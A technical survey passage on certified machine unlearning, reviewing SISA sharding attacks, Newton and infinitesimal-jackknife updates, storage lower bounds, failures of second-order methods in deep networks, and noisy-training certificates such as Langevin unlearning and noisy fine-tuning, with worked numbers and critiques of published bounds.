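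An attacker who sees only the predictions asks for the deletion of every pair that the ensemble classifies correctly. In each remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so the ensemble misclassifies every remaining record. Retraining would draw a new random split and get about two thirds of them right. With 100 pairs left, a fresh split would misclassify them all with probability (1/3)¹⁰⁰. Although SISA satisfies exact unlearning with ε = 0 when requests are independent of the split, an observer here can tell almost with certainty that the provider did not retrain. The attack works without access to the split, whereas Ginart and colleagues had warned about people who could see it.

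Gupta and colleagues repair the guarantee with differential privacy, applied to the algorithm's random choices instead of the training records. For example, the provider can add noise to the votes, so that the published predictions reveal little about how any one model sampled its data. Requests based on those predictions are then almost independent of the random choices, and the original proof nearly holds. If there are k independent random choices and the published results are (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to them, the unlearning ε rises by an amount of the order of

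ε²k + k√(δ/ε)

With 100 models that each sample their data independently, ε = 0.05 makes the first term 0.25. In experiments on three image datasets, noise too small to satisfy the theorem still defeated the paper's attack and barely reduced accuracy, but this doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

The problem does not arise if the provider draws all the randomness after the request, because earlier releases then can't reveal any of it. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm and the basic version of Descent-to-Delete work this way. Gupta and colleagues also include Guo and colleagues' method in this group, but it draws its random term before training, so this argument does not cover it.

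### Reusing one inverse Hessian

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm handles one batch. If requests arrive one at a time, each needs a new Hessian and a new inversion, which takes about d³ operations. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, avoid this with the infinitesimal jackknife, a technique from robust statistics. For each deleted record, the update is

new weights = current weights + (1/n)·H⁻¹·g

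where H is the Hessian on the full dataset and g is the gradient of the record's loss, both at the original weights. This is the influence function described earlier. Since H never changes, the provider inverts it once, and each request then takes only about d² operations. For 1,000 weights, that is a million instead of a billion.

The old Hessian still includes the deleted records, which adds an error. If C is the largest curvature of one record's loss, the bound on the residual becomes

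m²L²M/(n²λ³) + 2m²CL/(n²λ²)

The second term comes from not updating the Hessian. With the values used above and C = 0.26, it is about 0.00005 for one deletion, compared with 0.001 for the first term. Both terms grow as (m/n)², so the deletion capacity depends on n, d and ε just as before. But worst-case bounds like these can fail to reflect real differences in accuracy, such as the one Rubinstein and Hopkins proved between the Newton step and the influence function.

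Suriyakumar and Wilson also extend the method to penalties that lack a second derivative at some points, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. After the jackknife step, they solve a small optimisation problem that applies the penalty again. For predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, this saved much computation without lowering test accuracy.

They also found a gap in every approximate method published until then. Providers often choose λ by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out records best. The choice of λ therefore also depends on the data. Suppose cross-validation chooses λ = 0.01 on the full dataset but would have chosen 0.1 without the forget set. The unlearned model then approximates a model retrained with the wrong λ, and the noise is far too small to hide the difference.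 The certificates hold only if the provider fixed such settings without using the deleted records.

### What the provider has to store

Faster updates and smaller noise both depend on keeping something besides the model:

| Method | Stored besides the model | Work per request | Gap to hide is proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Nothing | None | m/n |
| Newton step | Hessian | About d³ operations | (m/n)² |
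| Infinitesimal jackknife | Inverse Hessian, original weights | About d² operations | (m/n)² |
| Descent-to-Delete | Retain set | I passes over the retain set | γ^I · m/n |

For a model with d weights, the Hessian has d² entries, however many records there are. If each record has d numbers, the Hessian takes up less space than the data only when there are more records than weights. Huang and Canonne point out that stored information is also a risk because someone may steal it. The certificate does not cover the jackknife's original weights and inverse Hessian, which still reflect the deleted records.

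Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that the simplest approach, storing nothing and working from the model and the forget set alone, is impossible for several standard learning algorithms. This is because two datasets can give the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

Their simplest example is a classifier that labels every number above some threshold as positive, and sets the threshold at the smallest positive training example. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100. One dataset has its smallest positive examples at 5 and 6, and another has them at 5 and 90, so both give a threshold of 5. After 5 is deleted, retraining gives 6 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. An algorithm that receives only the model and the forget set has the same input in both cases, so its output must have the same distribution.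 Wherever that distribution is centred, one of the two targets is at least 42 away. Hiding a gap of 42 with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes a standard deviation of about 200, twice the range of the numbers. Radić and colleagues show that the same conflict arises for other kinds of output, provided that the algorithm leaves a model nearly unchanged when nobody asks for a deletion. Without that condition, the algorithm could avoid the conflict by always returning the same useless threshold.

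The gap can be even larger for other learners. For the median of numbers between −c and c, deleting one record can separate the two targets by c, and deleting three can separate them by the full range, 2c. For a hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes, a single deletion can separate the targets by any distance, so no fixed amount of Gaussian noise gives a finite ε for all datasets.

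A learner can avoid the problem by storing more information in the model, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much it needs. In their construction, with a million possible threshold positions and 1,000 training records, the ordinary model carries about 10 bits of information about the data. To support up to 100 deletions almost exactly, it must carry about 1,000 bits, because successive deletions can expose one hidden example after another. In general, the requirement grows in proportion to m. These are worst cases over datasets and deletion requests, and looser guarantees need less information.

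Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty ½λw² on each weight, shows that trained weights can lack information needed for deletion. Suppose each record belongs to one category and has the label +1 or −1, and the model fits one weight per category. If a category has equally many of both labels, its weight is zero, whether it contains two records or six. With λ = 1, deleting one record labelled +1 should change the weight to −1/2 if there were two records and to −1/6 if there were six. The Hessian differs between these cases because it contains the number of records in each category. With the Hessian stored, the Newton step is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

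These lower bounds don't apply to differentially private models, even when nothing extra is stored. Deleting a few records barely changes the distribution of trained models, so two datasets that produce the same model can't have retraining targets that are far apart. The drawback is the lower deletion capacity.

For deep networks, many practical methods use only the model and the forget set, for example by training to increase the loss on the forgotten examples. Radić and colleagues note that such methods can work when the request is easy or the model is stable. However, a certificate must hold for every dataset and every permitted request, so good results on some of them are not enough to establish one.

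## 2022 to 2026: Newton updates in deep networks and the limits of the quadratic approximation

The Newton certificates for linear classifiers rely on strong convexity, which deep networks lack. Without it, the Newton step can move the weights the wrong way or much too far, and the retrained model may be far from the original. Researchers have tried adding curvature to the Hessian, recording each example's effect during training, and replacing one long step with several short ones. Each method improves the update in some settings, but none has given a deep network a proven certificate with a small ε.

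### How the Newton step fails

Suppose a model has one weight, and after a deletion the loss on the retain set is

L(w) = ¼w⁴ − ½w²

This loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a hump between them at 0. Its slope is w³ − w and its curvature is 3w² − 1, which is negative between about −0.58 and 0.58. The Newton step divides the slope by the curvature and reverses the sign:

| Original weight | Slope | Curvature | Newton step | New weight | Loss before | Loss after |
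|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.336 | −0.52 | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | −0.384 | 0.08 | 4.8 | 5.4 | −0.15 | 198 |

The nearest minimum to both starting points is at 1. At 0.4 the approximating parabola opens downwards, so the step moves towards its top and the loss rises. At 0.6 the parabola opens upwards but is almost flat, so its lowest point is far away, where the approximation no longer holds.

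If the curvature is zero in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse and the Newton step is undefined. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) identifies such degenerate Hessians as the main obstacle to extending the method from linear models to trained networks.

Even a step that reaches a minimum may reach a different one from retraining, because the minimum that retraining finds depends on where it starts. Gradient descent on this loss ends at 1 if it starts at 0.1 and at −1 if it starts at −0.1.

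Early stopping causes a different error, as in the average salary example. The Newton step moves the model toward the minimum of the loss, but a retrained model would also have stopped before reaching it.

The matrix is also too large to store. Even for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with about 11 million weights, it would fill about 480 terabytes.

### Tests against retraining

Influence functions use the same inverse Hessian as the Newton step, so tests of their accuracy show how much these problems matter. Koh and Liang removed single records, retrained, and compared the actual change in loss on a test example with the change influence functions predicted. The two matched closely for logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits.

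The match is much worse in large networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate influence estimates for small convolutional networks such as LeNet, but frequent errors for the much deeper and wider ResNet-50. At the scale of ImageNet, the estimates were highly imprecise. Their quality also depended on weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method for approximating the inverse Hessian, and the test example. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and the metrics behind them because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

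Part of the mismatch may arise because the estimates approximate something other than retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also found that the estimates matched retraining for logistic regression but not for multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks. The estimates for these networks were much closer to the result of adjusting the existing network to fit one record less well while keeping its weights and other predictions near their current values. That may be good enough for finding influential records, but it doesn't help with a certificate that uses the retrained model as its reference.

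Some authors have therefore kept the convexity assumption. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, extended influence-based updates to parts of records. To correct a wrong label, for example, the update replaces the gradient of the old record with that of the corrected one. A provider can also compute this update for a deep network, but the certificate covers only strongly convex losses. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026), which analyses long series of Newton updates, makes the same assumption. Its algorithms compute each step with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids inverting the Hessian.

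### Adding curvature

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction before computing the step. In the example above, λ = 1 moves a weight of 0.4 to 1.10 and a weight of 0.6 to 0.96, both close to the minimum at 1. The constant must be well above the magnitude of the most negative curvature. At 0.4, where the curvature is −0.52, λ = 0.53 leaves a damped curvature of only 0.01 and produces a step of 34.

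Damping also makes the step too short. With λ = 10, the weight moves only from 0.6 to 0.64. This happens even when the quadratic approximation is exact. After Rick's departure, the average salary should fall by 5, but a damped step with λ = 1 lowers it by only 2.5. In general, the step covers a fraction h/(h + λ) of the correct distance in a direction with curvature h. With λ = 200, it covers a third of the distance where the curvature is 100 and 0.5% where the curvature is 1.

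Damping also makes it possible to estimate the step without storing the Hessian. For a curvature h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

For h = 0.5, the running total is 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. For h = −0.5, the terms grow and the sum diverges, so the method needs positive curvature, which damping supplies. The same series works for a matrix once the matrix is divided by a number large enough to bring all its curvatures into the range where the series converges. Each new term requires only a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient and can be estimated from a random training example instead of the whole dataset. Koh and Liang found this estimate accurate for logistic regression.

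### A certificate without convexity

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, combine damping and this estimate with a limit C on the length of the weight vector. Whenever training makes the vector longer than C, they shorten it to C. The original and retrained weight vectors are therefore at most 2C apart, even if training ends in different minima.

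Let M limit how fast the Hessian changes, as before, and let λ_min be the lowest curvature at the original weights. Between the two models, the average Hessian differs from the one at the original weights by at most MC, and from the damped one by at most MC + λ. Multiplying this by the distance 2C bounds the gradient error, and dividing by the lowest damped curvature turns it into a distance:

residual ≤ 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

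The proof does not need convexity, but the bound is too weak to be useful. If the loss has any flat or downward-curving direction at the original weights, λ_min is zero or negative, so the right-hand side is at least 2C. The original model is already within 2C of the retrained one, so a provider could skip the Newton step and certify the result with no more noise, and usually less.

The bound also does not depend on the size of the forget set, so it is the same whether the provider deletes one record or half the dataset. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage for repeated requests, and they deleted 10,000 house-number images from a ResNet-18 in ten rounds with little loss of accuracy. But it also means that deleting one record requires as much noise as deleting thousands.

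Estimating the inverse Hessian adds a second term to the bound. Zhang and colleagues later corrected this term, having misread the notation of the result they took it from. With their constants for CIFAR-10, the corrected term exceeds 1,900 for any network with at least 10,000 weights. The bounds they published for that dataset go as low as 43.8, so they must come from the earlier formula. They also measured the actual distance to the retrained model:

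| λ | Published bound | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

C was 20 here, so even the lowest published bound is above the bound of 40 that holds without any update. The measured distances suggest that the update achieved very little. At λ = 10,000 the damped step is close to zero, so 26.17 is roughly the distance between the original and retrained models. Smaller values of λ allow longer steps, and those steps ended slightly further from the retrained model. Two weight vectors of length 20 in unrelated directions would be about 28 apart, so retraining seems to have led to a largely different set of weights.

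Hiding a distance of 26 with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 127 to every weight, though the model's whole weight vector has a length of at most 20.

### The constants and the ε reached

The formula holds only if its constants are correct. Zhang and colleagues enforced one of them and set most of the others by hand:

| Constant | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
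| C, limit on the length of the weights | 10 for MNIST, 20 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Enforced in training |
| M, rate of change of the Hessian | 1 | Assumed |
| L, rate of change of the gradient | 1 | Assumed |
| λ_min, lowest curvature | 0 | Assumed |
| λ, damping | 1 for MNIST, 200 for CIFAR-10, 2,000 for SVHN | Chosen |

Setting λ_min to zero assumes that the loss does not curve downward in any direction at the original weights, a property that non-convex networks lack. The theorem also requires λ to be larger than the size of the Hessian. On the MNIST network, λ was 1, while estimates from small batches put the Hessian's size at about 12. Zhang and colleagues reply that a smaller λ only raises the computed bound, but this does not prove that the formula still holds when λ is smaller than the theorem requires. They acknowledge that wrong constants make the reported certification level imprecise.

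They chose the noise first, to preserve accuracy, and then calculated ε. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for the other two datasets. They report ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1. At δ = 1 every algorithm satisfies the definition, and at ε = 100 the factor e^ε is about 10⁴³.

The true values of ε are higher still. For noise of 0.001 and a distance of 40, the classical Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 90,000 at δ = 0.1, but that formula is invalid for large ε. Balle and Wang's lower limit on the noise puts ε at 800 million or more. Zhang and colleagues mention that ε above 1 requires extra noise, but their algorithm uses the classical formula.

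With so little noise, accuracy barely changed. They removed 1,000 random images from each dataset and measured the F1 score, which here equals accuracy:

| Dataset and network | Images | Original | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | Test | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| | Forgotten | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | Test | 83.0% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| | Forgotten | 88.0% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
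| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Test | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| | Forgotten | 94.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the unlearned model classified the forgotten images almost as well as the original did, and about 5 points better than the retrained model did. Fisher noise, at the tiny scale used for this comparison, had no effect. The unlearned model did better on a relearning test, where it needed 25 passes to relearn the forgotten images, compared with 17 for the retrained model. However, Zhang and colleagues picked the relearning threshold by hand so that the methods would give different results.

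The method took less than a tenth as long as retraining, and on the MNIST network, estimating the inverse Hessian was 470 times as fast as computing it exactly. These results are useful for a heuristic, but the experiments do not support a meaningful certificate.

### Storing each record's effect on training

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, avoid the inverse Hessian by following the whole course of training. They imagine two training runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, one with a given record and one without it. Let e be the difference between the weights of the two runs. After a step that does not involve the record, the difference is approximately

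new e = (1 − ηh)·e

where η is the step size and h is the curvature at that moment. A step that does involve the record also adds η/B times its gradient, where B is the number of records in the batch. With many weights, the Hessian takes the place of h.

Carrying this calculation through to the end of training produces one vector per record. Adding a record's vector to the trained weights approximates retraining without that record. To delete several records, the provider adds the sum of their vectors. This is quick but approximate, because each vector assumes that the other records are still in the data.

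The method does not require training to reach a minimum, and it avoids the problem of many minima because both runs start from the same weights. Its accuracy still depends on the curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, a difference between the two runs' weights is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of −1, it is multiplied by 1.1 at each step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Approximation errors shrink or grow in the same way.

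The proven bound on the residual has the same form, proportional to the number of deleted records times ρ^T, where T is the number of training steps and ρ is the largest value of |1 − ηh| in any direction. For a strongly convex loss with small steps, ρ is below 1 and the bound falls exponentially with T. A single flat direction raises ρ to 1, and a direction of negative curvature raises it above 1. Qiao and colleagues say they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all the conditions of their theorem.

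Each vector has one entry per model parameter. For ResNet-18 that is 0.043 gigabytes per record, or about 2.2 terabytes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Computing one vector took 185 seconds, so computing all of them in sequence would take 107 days, while retraining the network took less than eight minutes. Qiao and colleagues suggest storing one vector per user instead of one per record. They also suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion request, because the vectors contain information about the data.

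On small models they compared the method with Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step and with the infinitesimal jackknife, removing 20% of the data one record at a time. The table gives the change in test accuracy relative to retraining, in percentage points:

| Model | Weights | Newton step | Jackknife | Stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 7,850 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −0.25 |
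| Convolutional network, MNIST | 21,840 | −10.25 | −11.00 | −2.25 |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 21,840 | −22.25 | −4.25 | −2.09 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 61,706 | −18.50 | −3.75 | −1.87 |

The logistic regression had a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻³. The convolutional network on MNIST lost less accuracy, but its guarantee of ε = 100 and δ = 0.1 gave almost no formal protection. The Newton step on that network also took about eight times as long as retraining.

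In these experiments, two second-order estimates, the Newton step and the jackknife, predicted the change in the convolutional network's weights well for some randomly chosen forget sets and badly for others. The stored vectors were more consistent. With 30% of the data removed, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on the forget set was 0.74 for the network and 0.96 for logistic regression.

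In tests on ResNet-18, Qiao and colleagues removed 50 images at a time and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the updated weights were only 0.06 from the retrained ones, and test accuracy was 79.62%, against 79.63% for retraining. On a set of 984 photographs of 29 people, where training was unstable, accuracy was 71.9%, against 80.9% for retraining. Hiding even the measured distance of 0.06 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.29 per weight. A certificate would need more noise because it has to cover the worst-case distance, which is larger.

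### Deletions that change the mix of data

Most experiments remove records at random, but real deletion requests may come mainly from one country or concern one sensitive topic. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) studied what happens when such requests change the make-up of the data.

Removing random records keeps the class proportions about the same, so the minimum of the loss moves little, but removing records mostly from one class can move it far. The bound on the quadratic approximation's error grows with the square of that distance for the gradient and with its cube for the loss.

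Guo and Cao replace the single Newton step with a series of steps inside a trust region, a zone around the current weights where they consider the approximation reliable. No step can be longer than the region's radius or the gradient divided by the highest local curvature. After each step, the algorithm compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall. It rejects the step and halves the radius if the actual fall is less than 10% of the prediction, and doubles the radius if the actual fall is at least 90% of the prediction.

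In the one-weight example, the curvature between −1 and 1 is at most 2, so the first step from 0.6 is at most 0.384/2 = 0.192. With this limit on each step, the weight goes from 0.6 to 0.79, 0.94 and 0.995, instead of jumping to 5.4.

To test the method, they removed images mainly from chosen classes, which changed the data distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.1. Removing up to 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images changed it by less than 0.00002. The table compares the trust-region method with that of Zhang and colleagues. Each gap is the retrained model's F1 score minus the unlearned model's, in percentage points:

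| Dataset | Gap, single damped step | Gap, trust region | Time, single damped step | Time, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.18 | 1.37 | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.28 | 3.15 | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN | 11.20 | 4.09 | 105 s | 355 s |

The trust region cut the accuracy gap between the unlearned and retrained models by about two thirds. It took more than three times as long as the single step, but still less time than retraining. Part of the improvement may come from differences between the retrained models, which on CIFAR-10 scored 78.4% for the single step and 76.8% for the trust region. The unlearned models scored 69.2% and 73.6%, so the trust region's unlearned model was about 4.5 points more accurate.

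Guo and Cao attribute the single step's larger gaps to excessive noise. They don't report ε, δ or the noise level for these experiments, so readers can't tell how much of the gaps came from noise and how much from a poor update, or whether the two methods offered the same protection.

Their proof again relies on a form of convexity, assuming that the curvature after damping is at least some μ > 0 everywhere the algorithm goes. The bound on the distance to the minimum then shrinks with every step, but with their settings for CIFAR-10, ten steps reduce it to 59% of its starting value at best. This minimum is also that of the loss with the damping penalty included. They list a penalty of 20 for the certificate and 0.0005 for training, and the bound leaves out the distance between the two resulting minima. Noisy fine-tuning, developed over the same period, obtains its certificates without a Hessian.

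## 2024 to 2026: noisy training in place of the Hessian

A Newton certificate requires a bound on the distance between the updated and retrained weights, and nobody has found a tight one for deep networks. Another family of methods continues training the model on the retain set and adds random noise during training. The forget set influenced only the starting weights, which become harder to infer from the result as the noisy steps accumulate. These methods require gradients but no Hessian.

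### How noisy steps hide the starting point

In the average salary example, the original weight is 505 and the retrained one is 500. Suppose the provider takes gradient steps of size 0.1 on the 25 remaining salaries and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 after each step. Compare two such runs, one starting from 505 and the other from 500. Each step shrinks the gap between their expected positions by 10%, while the noise builds up:

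| Steps | Gap between the runs | Accumulated noise | Gap divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 2.28 | 0.27 |

A ratio of 0.27 gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under Balle and Wang's exact condition, so 20 steps are enough. Descent-to-Delete would take 20 steps without noise and then add about the same amount of noise at the end. The advantage of noisy steps is that the provider has no noiseless weights to keep secret and can start the next deletion from the released model.

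The example depends on the loss curving upward. If the loss is flat, the gap stays at 5, and the ratio falls only because noise accumulates. The ratio takes 348 steps to reach 0.27, and by then the total noise is 18.7, as much as it would take to hide the original gap in a single step. If the curvature is −1, each step stretches both the gap and the earlier noise by 10%, and the ratio never falls below 2.3. A proof for deep networks therefore needs something other than the loss to keep the two runs close together.

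Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by iteration. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues proved it in 2018 for convex losses, where a small enough gradient step never moves two runs further apart. The proofs use the Rényi divergence, which generalises the KL divergence and has an order α > 1. Higher orders give more weight to rare outcomes. For two bell curves whose centres are r standard deviations apart, the divergence is αr²/2. A divergence of D in both directions implies (ε, δ)-indistinguishability with ε = D + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

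### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, use one noisy procedure for both training and unlearning. Each step is

new w = Π(w − η·g + σ√(2η)·z)

Here g is the gradient, η is the step size and z is fresh standard normal noise for every weight. Π pulls the weights back to a ball of radius R if they leave it. The provider trains this way until the distribution of the weights stops changing. Chien and colleagues prove that this final distribution is unique even for a non-convex loss, so it does not depend on where training began. To delete records, the provider replaces them with other records and runs K more steps.

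For a strongly convex loss, the divergence between the original and retrained models before unlearning is at most

D₀ = 4αm²L²/(λσ²n²)

where m is the number of deleted records, n the size of the dataset, L the greatest length of one record's gradient and λ the lowest curvature. Each further step multiplies this bound by about e^(−2ηλ/α) if the steps are small. With n = 10,000, L = 1, λ = 0.01, σ = 0.03 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the model already has ε ≈ 0.46 for one record before any unlearning step. For 100 records, ε starts at about 90, and the extra steps are needed to bring it down.

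The noise also adapts to the curvature automatically. In a direction with curvature h, its variance settles at about σ²/h, because the gradient pulls the weights back harder where the loss curves more sharply. The noise in variational forgetting has the same shape. Noisy training raises the training loss, including the penalty, by about σ²/2 per weight. For 784 weights and σ = 0.03, the increase is 0.35, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for a two-class classifier that guesses.

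The experiments used logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 8s and on CIFAR-10 features from a public network. For a single deletion, one step gave accuracy similar to that of retraining. For 100 deletions at ε = 1, accuracy was about 90% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Deleting in batches of 20 took 40% fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete, though batches of five could take more. Deleting all 100 at once took up to about 2,500 steps, while retraining took 10,000.

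These comparisons favour the method in some respects. The retrained model also had noise in every step, so matching it does not mean matching a classifier trained without noise. Retraining was slower because it started from weights centred on 1,000, far from the solution. Chien and colleagues set δ to 1/n, a level so weak that publishing one random training record would satisfy it.

For non-convex losses, the theorem still gives a finite rate, but Chien and colleagues call the bound too loose for practical use. If the ball has radius 1 and each step adds noise of 0.1 per weight, the bound guarantees a substantial fall in the divergence only after more than 10¹⁷⁰ steps. The loss from the previous section, ¼w⁴ − ½w², shows why non-convexity can slow unlearning so much. Its two minima are separated by a hump of height ¼, and until noise carries the weight over the hump, the weight's position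 still depends on which side it started on. With σ = 0.1, the expected number of steps to cross is more than e^(0.25/0.01), or about 70 billion.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Langevin unlearning cannot certify deletions from a model already trained without noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) uses ordinary gradient descent. The provider trains for T steps, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) K steps before the end, and adds Gaussian noise only to the model it releases. After a deletion request, the provider returns to the checkpoint, takes K gradient steps on the retain set and adds noise again. Without a saved checkpoint, the provider can reconstruct one by working backwards from the final weights, solving for the weights before each gradient step.

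Here the argument concerns two runs from the same starting weights, one on all the data and one on the retain set. They drift apart as training goes on, so an earlier checkpoint is closer to the retraining run. If β limits the size of the curvature, upward or downward, the required noise for ε up to 1 is

σ = 2mL·h(K)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (βnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηβ)^K

The first factor of h(K) covers the drift up to the checkpoint. The second covers the K steps after it, each of which can multiply the gap by 1 + ηβ because the loss may curve downward. Rewinding to the start of training makes h zero, and the method becomes retraining without noise.

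The powers make this bound grow very quickly. For one deletion from 10,000 records, with L = β = 1, η = 0.01, T = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, repeating half of the training requires noise of about 20 per weight, and repeating 999 of the 1,000 steps still requires 0.2. The bound is useful only if ηβT is small, which means short training, small steps or low curvature.

Mu and Klabjan removed all the data of a random group of users, 1–2% of the dataset, which is closer to a real request than removing random records. A small network predicted whether hospital patients would stay longer than a week, and a ResNet-18 classified celebrity photographs by gender. For the main comparison they added noise of 0.01 per weight, without deriving it from the formula. The table gives the AUC, here for how well the model separates positive from negative examples:

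| Share of training repeated | Hospital stays, new data | Faces, new data | Faces, deleted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10% | 0.733 | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| 36–37% | 0.733 | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| 74% | 0.733 | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| 100%, no noise | 0.732 | 0.984 | 0.946 |

The hospital model lost nothing, but the face model lost about 3 points on new data even when the provider repeated three quarters of the training. Mu and Klabjan also ran a membership attack comparing the models before and after deletion. On the face data, its AUC was 0.81 against noiseless retraining and between 0.68 and 0.77 against the rewound models, so noise gave some protection that exact retraining does not.

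Separate tests on the hospital data varied ε and used the noise level given by the theorem. Even in these tests, the certificate is only approximate, because Mu and Klabjan estimated β and L from samples and trained on large batches, while the proof assumes that every step uses the full dataset.

### Noisy fine-tuning without assumptions about the loss

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, remove the need to know β. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, works on a model from any training algorithm and allows any loss. The provider first clips the weight vector, shortening it to length C₀ if it is longer. It then takes T steps on the retain set:

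new w = w − η·(clipped gradient + λw) + noise

The clipped gradient has length at most C₁, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. After these steps, the provider can continue ordinary training on the retain set without weakening the certificate.

Earlier proofs relied on convexity, but with clipping the proof works for any loss. Clipping limits how far a run from the original model can be from a run from the retrained model. After the first clipping, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. In each step, weight decay multiplies this gap by 1 − ηλ, and the clipped gradients can add at most 2ηC₁, which happens if they point in opposite directions.

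The proof then lets the noise of each step hide part of the gap. If one step hides a shift of length a, the divergence at order α rises by αa²/(2σ²). Without weight decay, the total to hide is 2C₀ + 2ηC₁T. Splitting it equally over the steps gives the smallest sum, and the noise per step is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

The best number of steps is C₀/(ηC₁). With weight decay, the contribution of C₀ falls exponentially with T. The simple formula for weight decay requires ηλ > ½, so each step would remove more than half of every weight. For their experiments, Koloskova and colleagues use a more precise bound that also allows weaker decay.

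In a second version, the provider clips the whole model to length C₂ at every step and then adds noise. Clipping leaves any two models at most 2C₂ apart, so their noisy versions overlap to some extent wherever the models started. Each step therefore multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1 and leaves ε unchanged. For ε = 1 and noise of 1.34·C₂ per weight, that factor is about 0.32, so 11 steps bring δ below 10⁻⁵.

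The main test removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights. The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy, including the ordinary training after the noisy steps:

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

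The speedup over retraining was largest at accuracies too low to be useful, and it shrank as training continued. Koloskova and colleagues also froze a ResNet-18 trained on public images and applied unlearning only to a three-layer network of about 20,000 weights on top. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, against 34 for retraining.

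They state ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for these results, but the noise they list for gradient clipping is too small for that guarantee. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, C₀ is 20, C₁ is 10, η is 0.01, λ is 50 and the noise is 0.257 per weight for 11 steps. By their theorem, the two runs can end 0.42 apart, while the accumulated noise is 0.30. The ratio of distance to noise is 1.4, but ε = 1 allows only 0.27, so a certificate with ε = 1 would need more than five times the noise. Their other gradient-clipping settings for ε = 1 give the same ratio, which corresponds to an ε of about 7 at this δ.

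### Why accuracy collapses

Spreading the noise over many steps makes it smaller in each step but not in total. With C₀ = 1 and ηC₁ = 0.001, the best number of steps is 1,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each step then adds noise of 0.64 per weight, compared with 9.7 for adding it all at once. Over 1,000 steps this accumulates to about 20. The method can help only if the gradient steps repair the damage from the noise between additions. But clipping limits each gradient step to a length of 0.001, while in a network with 20,000 weights the noise vector of a single step has a length of about 91.

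Clipping the model removes what it has learned even faster. In one of their selected settings, Koloskova and colleagues shortened the entire weight vector to length 0.1, then added noise of length about 11 in each of ten steps. In another run, accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining after about one epoch of ordinary training. They take this recovery as a sign that the weights still held useful information.

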